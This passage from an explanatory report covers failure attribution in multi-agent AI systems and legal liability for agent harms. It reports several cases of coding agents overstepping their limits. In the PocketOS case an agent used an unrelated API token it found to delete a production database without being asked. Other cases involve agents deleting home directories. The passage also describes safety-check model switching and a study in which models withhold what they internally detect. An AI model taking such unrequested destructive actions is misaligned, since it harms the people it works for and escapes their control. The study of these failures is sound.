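The Who&When logs also leave out what each agent had read, recording only what it wrote. In the blender case, such a log would show the policy sub-agent recommending a refund, but not whether it had received the old page, the current one or both. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from logs like these.

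The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failures with full traces, which include each component's complete input, the tool logs, the system's settings and a description of its design. The best method that worked only from the traces used a small agent that could search them for what it needed. It identified the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3%.

| What the search agent could see | Right component | Right step |
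|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and inputs, without settings or design | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

Full traces raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step by about three quarters. These scores assume the investigator has the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the search agent's accuracy fell to 59.1% for the component and 26.1% for the step. With the answer and the ability to rerun the system to test possible causes, it reached 33.3% for the step.

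Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. Accuracy in identifying the decisive step was 8% when it fell in the first third of a run and 52% when it fell in the last third. An early error in the plan may cause no visible damage until much later, as with the planner's omission in the blender case.

Newer models do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested more recent models on Who&When. On short runs, averaging 9 steps, GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step 52.4% of the time. On long runs, averaging 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 was best at finding the right step, at 39.3%, while Opus 5 named the right agent 82.1% of the time. The long-run percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs. If so, one more correct answer would have added nearly 4 points. In the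 2025 study, each of the three methods using GPT-4o found the right step in fewer than 9% of the long runs, and a combination of the all-at-once and step-by-step methods reached 12.3%.

Zheng and colleagues used the logs without inputs, and Chen and colleagues used older models, so a current model with full traces would probably do better than both. It would still have to improve a lot before the shop could rely on its answer about a single refund without checking.

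In the October study, the researchers also trained "probes", which are simple classifiers, to identify the faulty step from the internal activity of seven small open models as they processed the log. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short runs, while asking the model directly worked at most 14.3% of the time. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. They narrowed it by strengthening the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the error and the parts that produced the answer.

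The name is a little too strong. The probes were trained on examples labelled with the experts' answers, and the models weren't given such examples when asked directly. A probe might therefore have learned what kind of step these experts tended to blame. When asked directly, Opus 5 also did slightly better on the short runs than any probe on a small model.

A company that wants to examine every failure also has to consider time and cost. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) notes that having a language model read whole logs is slow and expensive. It proposes a small specialised system that takes 79% less time than the fastest method of that kind.

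### Testing a suspicion by running the system again

A diagnosis made by reading the trace is a hypothesis that engineers can test. Ma and colleagues' system divides a failed session at each point where the agents made a new plan, then uses a language model to generate a hypothesis about what went wrong in each part. It rewrites the suspect instruction or plan, keeps everything before it, and reruns the agents from there. This turned 18% of the failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. The reruns confirmed or refuted between 30 and 60% of the hypotheses and left the rest unresolved.

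One successful rerun after an edit is little evidence that the edit fixed the failure, because an agent may behave differently even when nothing has changed. Suppose the shop reruns the blender case unchanged 100 times, and the agent pays the wrong refund in 70 of them. An edit that does nothing would then appear to solve the problem in about three of every ten reruns. The engineers have to run the original and edited versions many times and compare how often each fails.

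They also have to restore the policy folder, the order record and the customer notes to how they were on the day of the original run, and replace the refund tool with a dummy that doesn't pay the customer again.

### The deleted home directory

A case from August 2026 shows how quickly people can accept a plausible cause for a failure. In *Bad news*, a thread on X, Guillemot (2026) describes how Claude deleted his home directory, the folder containing his own files. Agents had been filling his disk with temporary files, so he asked Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, to build a safe way to delete them.

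He told Fable that its script felt over-complicated. Fable then began an adversarial review of its own design, which he hadn't requested. The review triggered Anthropic's automatic safety checks twice, and the session moved first to the weaker Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 correctly noticed that a link inside the temporary folder could cause files elsewhere to be deleted. It wrote a script that was supposed to block deletions outside that folder and tested it by telling it to delete the home directory, but the script did not block the command.

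This sequence rests on Guillemot's own account, but two Anthropic help pages confirm that such switches happen. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that switching is on by default, that users can turn it off, and that a notice and a label show which model answered. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the second kind of switch, from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, which happens when a request looks like offensive cybersecurity.

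The claim that the switch contributed to the deletion is conjecture. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* says only that the downgrade "may have contributed". The article also reports that Anthropic's harness flagged the script as risky enough to change models. However, Anthropic doesn't list file deletion among the triggers, and the harness might instead have mistaken an adversarial review for a cyberattack. That explanation doesn't quite fit either, because the current help page says cybersecurity requests go from Fable straight to Opus 4.8, whereas Guillemot's session went through Opus 5. Anthropic may have changed the routing since August, or a different check may have caused the first switch.

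Other models have made similar mistakes without any reported switch. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes one such case. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex. Most often, users had given it full access with no sandbox, and the model tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder and deleted the real one by mistake. These cases show that a model can make this kind of error without a downgrade, but not how likely Fable was to make it in Guillemot's session.

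A useful experiment would be to restart the session just before the first switch, many times with Fable and many times with Opus 4.8, and compare how often each deletes the files. Each run would use a disposable copy of the machine. Someone could attempt this because the AI session logs survived the deletion. Even without the experiment, we know that the files would have survived whichever model was running if the agent had lacked permission to delete the home directory. But a missing permission limit is not a step in the trace, so a method that has to choose a step could not identify it as the cause.

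### Records that make tracing possible

In both cases, an investigator needs to know more than the order in which components produced their outputs.

| Record | What it would reveal about the blender refund |
|---|---|
| Full trace, with inputs | Whether the policy sub-agent received the old page, the current page or both |
| Component versions | Which model, prompts and search index to use when rerunning the case |
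| Permissions | Whether the refund tool could have paid without the evaluator's approval |
| Memory changes | Whether a customer note influenced the decision, and which conversation produced it |
| Provenance | Whether the 30-day rule came from the shop's folder or from the customer's own message |

Provenance means where each input and instruction came from. A rule from the returns team and a sentence typed by a customer can look much alike once they are in the context window, so the harness has to record the origin of each before combining them.

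Version records are sometimes easy to get. Anthropic's programming interface can retry a blocked request on another model and mark the response to show that it did, according to a developer guide from the company. If the shop's harness discarded that mark, an engineer might spend days testing the wrong model.

A record of the full prompts would also have helped diagnose the Claude Code bug that Anthropic took more than a week to confirm. Someone reading only Claude's replies could tell that it had become forgetful, but not that older reasoning was disappearing from its prompts.

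The shop's trace ends where the tracking vendor's server returns "delivered", and only the vendor can look up why the server returned that status.

### Explicit provenance and its costs

Hu and colleagues want builders to design provenance records into the system from the start. They argue that ordinary logs cover the failures of single components and arrive too late to prevent harm. The provenance records would have to let people measure what each party contributed, connect that measurement to verified events, and be available during the run so that someone can intervene.

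They define a party's causal contribution to a harm as

κ = Pr[harm | the run] − Pr[harm | the run without that party's relevant decisions]

In the blender case, the agent wrongly paid the refund in 70 of 100 unchanged reruns. Suppose that number falls to 5 when the agent gets the current page, 10 when the plan includes the missing check, and 20 when the evaluator looks at dates. The contributions are then 0.65 for whoever maintains the folder, 0.60 for whoever built the planner and 0.50 for whoever built the evaluator. They add up to 1.75, more than the total risk of 0.70, because each correction would prevent many of the same refunds. Making the shares add up to 100% requires rescaling these numbers, which is one more convention. Hu and colleagues treat κ as a guide to the evidence investigators should seek, since nobody can observe it directly.

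The programme has four stages. During design, builders map which components depend on which, and who supplies each one. During engineering, they add structured records and a monitor that estimates the risk of failure during a run. Before deployment, people write down each party's obligations and the harms it could foresee, and rehearse what to do after an incident. Once the system is in use, researchers look for gradual harms that no single run would reveal, such as a narrowing of users' choices.

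Hu and colleagues tested the monitoring part on four sets of agent tasks, and their trained monitors predicted failure far better than chance. On web-browsing tasks, one warning sign was a badly aimed search query, which had a risk score of 0.51 and typically came a quarter of the way through the run, early enough that someone could intervene. The researchers also treat the query as evidence of causation, and attribute it to a skill developer who failed to set limits on searching. But their results show only that such queries tend to precede failure, not that the query caused the failure, let alone that the developer caused the query.

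The proposal would require the shop to verify, before deployment, every combination of components that might run together, and its seven removable components alone give 128 combinations. Hu and colleagues concede that the costs of recording and verification favour large companies. They reply that lack of trust is the real limit on the use of agents, and cite research in which public trust limited the adoption of self-driving cars. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but a small shop would pay the full cost of its own records and gain only a little from the general trust they created.

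Storing every prompt would take the shop little space. Because the harness resends the history with each call, a case with 20 calls that each add 1,000 tokens produces 210,000 tokens of input. At roughly four characters per token, 20,000 such cases a month would fill about 17 gigabytes. The prompts from a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls take up far more space, since the total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Engineers can reduce this by storing only what changed between prompts. Copies of databases and web pages for reruns take up more space than the prompts.

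Privacy is harder to deal with, because full traces of refund cases contain names, addresses, photographs of people's kitchens and anything else customers mention, and these details are often copied into the inputs of several components. The shop could limit who may read the traces and delete them after a month. But a false note in memory may take longer than that to cause a wrong refund, and the conversation that produced it would then be gone. The shop might keep a brief record of where each note came from for longer than the conversation itself, and accept that some failures will stay unexplained.

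### A complete log and an explanation

A perfect record of the blender refund might show that the evaluator received the old page, with its date at the top, and approved the refund anyway. Even then, it would not show why the date did not affect the model's decision.

Zhu and colleagues discuss methods that explain a model's decision by measuring how much each part of the input affected it, or by looking for a small change to the input that would have reversed it. Researchers developed most of these methods for models that make a single prediction, so an explanation of the evaluator's approval would not cover the search ranking or the plan that led to it. How an agent breaks down its goal and chooses between options also remains largely hidden. Zhu and colleagues therefore want builders to make whole systems interpretable from the start, instead of explaining one model after something has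 gone wrong.

Asking the model is easy but unreliable. It writes its reply after the fact, and the reply may not describe the process that produced the approval. If the gap Zheng and colleagues found is real, a model can also contain information that it doesn't express when asked. A deployer can't always record the reasoning as it happens, either. For example, Anthropic blocks requests that try to extract its models' full reasoning, although users can still ask why Claude did something.

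Engineers can learn a lot without looking inside the model. They could move the date next to the 30-day rule, run the evaluator a hundred times and count the approvals. If approvals fall sharply, the repair works and the engineers have reason to think the date's position mattered. That may be enough for the shop, which mainly needs to stop paying for late returns, but it doesn't fully explain how the model reached its decision.

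To settle how well failures can be traced to their causes, researchers would need to plant known faults in realistic systems, both one at a time and in combination. They would then need to measure how often investigators with full traces and repeated reruns find the faults without being told where they are.

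## Who should answer for a failure to which many parties contributed?

People can agree on how a failure happened and still disagree about who should answer for it. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing), a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Four companies contributed to the deletion, and each could have made it less likely or less harmful.

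*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production data. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a kind of password for programs. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single request. The volume, which held the production data, was deleted in nine seconds.

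Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that the company had no idea it could also delete volumes. The backups disappeared too, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

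Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that PocketOS has all its data back and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than Crane had feared, but the recovery came too late for Saturday's customers.

### What each company controlled

| Company | What it controlled | What could have prevented or limited the loss |
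|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the deployer | The token, the files the agent could read, its own copies of the data | Keeping the token out of the agent's reach, or a recent backup elsewhere |
| Cursor, the coding-tool maker | The harness, with its rules and approval steps | Holding the command until a person approved it |
| Anthropic, the model developer | The model's training | A model that asked before deleting anything |
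| Railway, the cloud host | Token permissions, deletion, backups | A delay during which the customer could undo the deletion |

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and the agent's prompt included rules against running them unless the user asked. Crane argues that a prompt is only advice to a model, so the systems that carry out the model's requests have to enforce the limits. He criticises Railway for deleting the volume without confirmation, for storing backups alongside the original data, and for promoting a connection for AI agents the day before. He left Anthropic's share of the blame for a later post.

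Abdelwahab concedes part of this. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour window. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access, but Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab adds that this token had the widest access possible, though Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. This answers much of Crane's complaint, but no token on Abdelwahab's list is restricted to one kind of operation, so PocketOS may have had no way to get a token that could only change domains.

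Many readers blamed Crane. The French site Numerama covered the reaction under the headline *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026). On Railway's own forum, a reply to sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* said customers should be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file, as Crane had. The critics have a point, since PocketOS could have moved the key and stored backups elsewhere without anyone's help. But Crane didn't know what the key could do, which weakens their argument.

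Crane also wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. This would cause trouble for ordinary scripts, which call the API with no one present to confirm. The 48-hour delay gives much the same protection without requiring confirmation. Railway introduced it within days for all its customers, who could not have made the change themselves.

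The agent listed the rules it had broken, in what Crane calls a confession. Such a confession is weak evidence, and an agent can't pay compensation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, points out that the threat of dismissal or liability doesn't deter an agent either. Someone else has to answer for what it does, and there are four main proposals for who that should be.

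### Making the deployer answer for everything

IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. This is simple for customers, because someone whose refund goes wrong deals with the kitchen shop and has probably never heard of the company that tracks its parcels. The shop also chose the components, profits from the system and is the only party that can test all the components together.

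The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave a general reason for such a rule in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the case of the mixer refunded unseen, that was the shop, which only had to make the refund tool wait for the warehouse to check the return.

In the PocketOS case, the same reasoning supports holding the supplier, Railway, responsible. A delay on deletions cost Railway little and protected every customer. Without it, thousands of customers would each have had to check their tokens and arrange other backups. If deployers always bear the loss, suppliers have less reason to make such changes.

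IMDA says deployers should settle these matters in their contracts, including security and performance guarantees. They should ask suppliers for disclosures about what an agent can do, logs of its tool calls and keys with limited permissions. If a supplier can't provide these, the deployer should consider another product or restrict what the agent can reach. A bank can negotiate such terms, but a small shop usually has to accept the supplier's standard contract or go without the product.

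### Making each supplier answer for its part

Crane's post is largely a case for supplier responsibility. Hu and colleagues put the idea more carefully, proposing that a party bears some responsibility if it contributed to a harm it should have foreseen. Suppliers know their own components best, and a supplier with thousands of customers can learn from a failure that each customer would see only once.

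American courts have begun to consider claims of this kind. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claims against the chatbot's maker, and let a claim against Google proceed on the theory that it had made a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

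Supplier responsibility is hard to apply when no component is faulty. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why investigators fail to find the cause of a failure. The record may be incomplete, it may be complete but hard to interpret, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. They call the third case "diffuse causation". Better records can help with the first two, but a failure with diffuse causation can only be attributed to all the participating agents together.

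The mixer refund resembles this case because each component worked as intended. If each supplier answers only for defects in its own component, most suppliers owe nothing, and whoever suffered the loss bears it.

### Liability without fault, backed by insurance

Another approach is strict liability, which makes companies pay for harm even if nobody proves they were careless. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued for strict liability for defective consumer software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), partly because so many people contribute to a program that each can deny being at fault. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) makes a similar case for applying strict liability to the most dangerous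 systems.

Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to argue about what a reasonable engineer would have done. It also gives companies a financial reason to prevent failures that no regulator has thought of. Insurers can add pressure by charging less for safer systems or by demanding records. Reid and colleagues note that AIUC-1, a standard linked to insurance for AI agents, requires logs of the full chain of actions.

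Insurance works best when losses are independent, but agents built on the same model can all fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. It expects ten claims a year, or $1 million in payments. If the shops' losses are independent, the insurer will face more than twenty claims in fewer than one year in 500. If every loss comes from the same bad model update, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. The average yearly payment is the same, but an insurer that could easily survive the first pattern might go bankrupt under the second.

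Insurers also need to know how often agents fail, and a single configuration may not last long enough for anyone to find out. Some insurers are already avoiding the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Without insurance, a company held strictly liable may be unable to pay the victim.

### Naming one owner

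The Australian Government's *Whole of AI lifecycle*, an addition to its technical standard for AI, says agencies must assign human accountability for decisions that result from agentic systems. It suggests making a person accountable even when agents make the decisions themselves over many steps, and also for the outcomes of systems with several agents.

Reid and colleagues give the best reason for this. If some failures have no decisive step, an organisation can't wait until afterwards to find the person responsible. It can assign accountability in advance to a system owner or whoever holds a particular role. An owner would also give the kitchen shop one person with authority to refuse a new component or remove an old one, which it has lacked throughout its agent's growth.

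Much depends on what the person is responsible for. Reid and colleagues also recommend linking each agent's identity to a named owner. If the shop gave each sub-agent a different owner and stopped there, every owner could correctly report that their agent had worked, and nobody would answer for the mixer refund.

Naming an owner can also turn that person into a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the power to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and reverse its actions. They also recommend capping each reviewer's workload and adding known errors to the queue to see how many the reviewer catches. The shop employee who approves refunds from one-line summaries has neither the power nor the information to be a real owner, so a manager who can change the summaries would be a better choice.

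Naming an owner inside a company doesn't settle which company pays, so the four proposals are partly compatible. The shop could compensate its customer at once, recover some of the money from a supplier or insurer, and make one of its managers responsible for preventing a repeat. Most of the disagreement is about who bears the final cost and how much an injured person has to prove.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

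Directive 2024/2853 comes closest to strict liability for AI systems in general. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The 1985 directive still governs older products.

Software counts as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the product's manufacturer if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer had agreed to include it. A component can be a connected digital service, so this rule could cover a language model, a search service or a parcel-tracking tool.

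The definition of a manufacturer is also broad. DataGuidance quotes it as including anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a shop that builds its own refund agent could be liable as the agent's manufacturer.

The *EU product liability directive 101 chart* explains that several companies can be jointly and severally liable for the same damage. Suppose a shop, a tool vendor and a model developer are all liable for €10,000 of damage to a customer, and the fair shares are 50% for the shop, 30% for the vendor and 20% for the developer. The customer can collect the full €10,000 from any of them. If the vendor is bankrupt, the other two have to cover its €3,000. A manufacturer can also agree by contract not to recover money from a small supplier of a software component. This protects small suppliers but may leave the shop with their share.

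The directive still requires the claimant to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but it makes proof easier in technically complex cases. Under Article 10, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove, even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence. The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption. The court must also presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.

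EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* states that only natural persons can claim compensation. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. Even if these rules had already applied, PocketOS would have had no claim, because it is a company and lost business data. The kitchen shop couldn't use them to recover the $250 it paid for the mixer.

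Claims for losses like these depend on contracts and on each country's rules about negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### When a new component changes who is responsible

Under the Product Liability Directive, a company legally becomes the manufacturer of someone else's product if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A modification is substantial if product safety rules treat it as such. If those rules set no threshold, the modification must both change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

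Suppose the kitchen shop buys a finished refund agent and adds memory. If the vendor built the agent for customers to extend and considered memory in its risk assessment, the addition probably isn't substantial and the vendor remains the manufacturer. If the vendor never expected the addition and false notes in memory create a new danger, the shop may become the manufacturer instead. This may discourage vendors from considering closely what their customers will add.

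The definition refers to a single modification, but agentic systems usually grow through many small ones. Retrieval, a tracking tool, a planner and three sub-agents might each fall below the threshold, even though together they turn a simple agent into a very different system. A court would have to decide whether to judge them one at a time or compare the final system with the original. According to DataGuidance, the directive also treats a product as newly supplied if a software update has substantially modified it, so a later change could bring an agent from early 2026 under the new directive.

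The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea to assign regulatory duties. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to any company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider must still cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

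Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to meet its duties. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

The EU has since postponed these rules through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. DLA Piper adds that the regulation makes the contractual side of the AI value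 chain more explicit.

An ordinary refund agent isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 25 wouldn't require an agreement between the shop and its suppliers. If the shop later adapted the evidence sub-agent to rank job applicants, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties it never had as a retailer, even though an engineer might see the change as a new prompt and one more tool.

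### A chatbot before a tribunal

The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the website, which the chatbot linked to, the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

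Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

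Moffatt didn't have to show why the chatbot had contradicted the page. The tribunal treated both as parts of one website for which Air Canada was responsible, which is how a customer sees it. But the case offers limited guidance, because it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement rather than an action such as deleting data. Moffatt also sued only the airline, so the tribunal didn't have to divide the loss between Air Canada and a supplier.

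California has since ruled out a similar defence. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a Californian lawsuit over a case like PocketOS, neither the model developer nor the toolmaker could escape liability just because the agent had acted on its own.

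AB 316 still lets defendants dispute what caused the harm, argue that they could not have foreseen it, and point to the fault of others. A company can no longer argue that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted how its agent would interact with another company's tool. The law establishes that a person or company must answer for what an AI does, but it doesn't help a court choose among several that contributed to the harm.

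### Official guidance on agents

Governments have been more specific in their guidance than in their laws. Singapore launched a voluntary framework on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA published a longer version in May. The framework suggests that companies divide responsibilities among senior leaders, product teams, security teams and users. Senior leaders, for example, would decide what agents may do and which data they may access. It also recommends that a human approve any irreversible action, such as permanently deleting data, before an agent takes it.

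The May version adds that companies should decide in advance which events will trigger a review, such as a model update, a modified tool, worse performance or a new legal requirement. Changing a few words in a prompt may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. A change that affects high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

This is the clearest official advice on accumulation, but its ranking of changes is open to question. Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code changed only a prompt, yet they lowered its quality. A company that bases how carefully it reviews a change on the change's size could make the same mistake. The shop would do better to base its review on what the component can affect, so that even a one-line edit to the refund policy prompt gets a full set of tests.

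In IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD applies a stricter rule to bought components. By default, it confines outside vendors' agents to those vendors' own systems. Vendors test their agents on their own platforms but may not have tested them across several, and the rule prevents agents from being combined across platforms unnoticed. At PwC Singapore, the development team watches for model changes and handles them through a formal process, so users don't have to notice them.

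The Australian Government standard binds agencies where it uses the word "must". Agencies must assign human accountability, maintain oversight and explain how their systems reach decisions. Suggested methods include documenting each agent's responsibilities at every stage of deployment and defining who is accountable for data from outside systems. The standard also says agencies should establish an orchestration layer, so following the guidance can add a component.

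Reid and colleagues analyse these systems by how much control one organisation has, but don't propose rules. In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent and can apply all the controls itself. When several organisations share a system, they need common identities, joint tests and logs that nobody can secretly alter. On the open internet, a company has to treat every unknown agent as a possible attacker. The refund agent seems to fit the simplest case only while customers make their requests themselves. If a customer sends her own agent to ask for the refund, the shop's system includes an agent that the shop doesn't govern, even though none of its engineers added anything.

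They recommend testing all the agents together, in the configuration the company will deploy, over many rounds of interaction. A company that follows this advice would have to repeat the test after a significant change.

| Rule or guidance | Who answers | What follows when a component is added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of the product and of defective components | A substantial modification outside the manufacturer's control can make the modifier the manufacturer |
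| AI Act, Article 25 | The provider of a high-risk system | A substantial modification or new high-risk purpose transfers the provider's duties |
| AB 316 | No single party; developers, modifiers and users all lose the autonomy defence | No review duty |
| IMDA | The deployer | A review that depends on the risk of the change |
| Australian Government | A person whom the agency assigns | Up-to-date documentation of each agent's responsibilities |
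| Reid and colleagues | Owners and roles that the organisation chooses in advance | A test of the whole system as deployed |

### A cracked kettle and a scalded hand

The simplest claim against the kitchen shop comes from a customer whose kettle arrived cracked and whose valid refund request the agent refused. EU consumer law already makes the seller liable for faulty goods, and for the first year it generally presumes that a fault was there on delivery. She doesn't need to know that an evaluator blocked the refund or which company supplied the evaluator. Few people will go to court over a kettle, so IMDA's advice that companies give customers a human contact for disputed decisions may help her more than a right to sue.

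The law is less helpful with this more serious failure. Suppose she sends a photograph of the crack and asks whether she can use the kettle until a replacement arrives. The evidence sub-agent describes the damage as cosmetic, retrieval finds a page saying that surface marks are harmless, and the agent tells her she can use the kettle. It splits, and boiling water scalds her hand.

If the shop put the agent into service after 9 December 2026, she could bring a claim under the new directive. The directive covers her kind of injury, and the shop is arguably the agent's manufacturer. The shop couldn't avoid liability just because its engineers added the sub-agent later, since they controlled that change. If the model was itself defective, she could also sue its developer. The developer would probably reply that the fault lay in the shop's design, a defence open to component makers.

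She would first face the question of whether bad advice is a product defect. The directive's introduction says that information is not a product, so the shop could argue that the agent only gave her information. She could answer that the software was defective because it produced unsafe instructions from a photograph of a cracked kettle. No court has yet settled the point under the new directive.

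Even if she wins that argument, she has to show that a defect is likely, and one wrong answer may not be enough. The agent might give safe advice to 997 of every 1,000 customers who ask about damaged kettles. The directive's standard is the safety that people are entitled to expect, and it sets no acceptable failure rate. Her lawyers could rerun the conversation many times, but only if they can get the same model, prompts, documents and notes. The shop may have replaced several of these since her injury.

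She also depends on the shop's records. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the shop to disclose its trace and can hold a refusal against it. The outcome is less certain if the shop deleted the trace after a month to protect customers' privacy, well before she sued. The duty to disclose covers evidence that the shop has, and lawyers could argue about whether it should have kept more. Logging every handoff, as Reid and colleagues recommend, would help her, but their recommendation gives her no right to the log.

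If the shop compensated her and then tried to recover some of the money, it would need to show which supplier's component contributed and by how much, and standard contracts often limit what a supplier owes. The tracking vendor had nothing to do with this injury. The model developer could point out that the shop wrote the sub-agent's instructions, and the search company could point out that it correctly returned the page the shop had stored. The shop would probably pay most of the cost, which seems fair here because it alone decided to let the system give safety advice.

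For PocketOS, the same approach would have left most of the loss with the customer, although Railway could have prevented it most easily. A body of court judgments dividing losses between deployers and their suppliers would settle the dispute if combined with insurers' records showing which party's changes reduced the number of failures.
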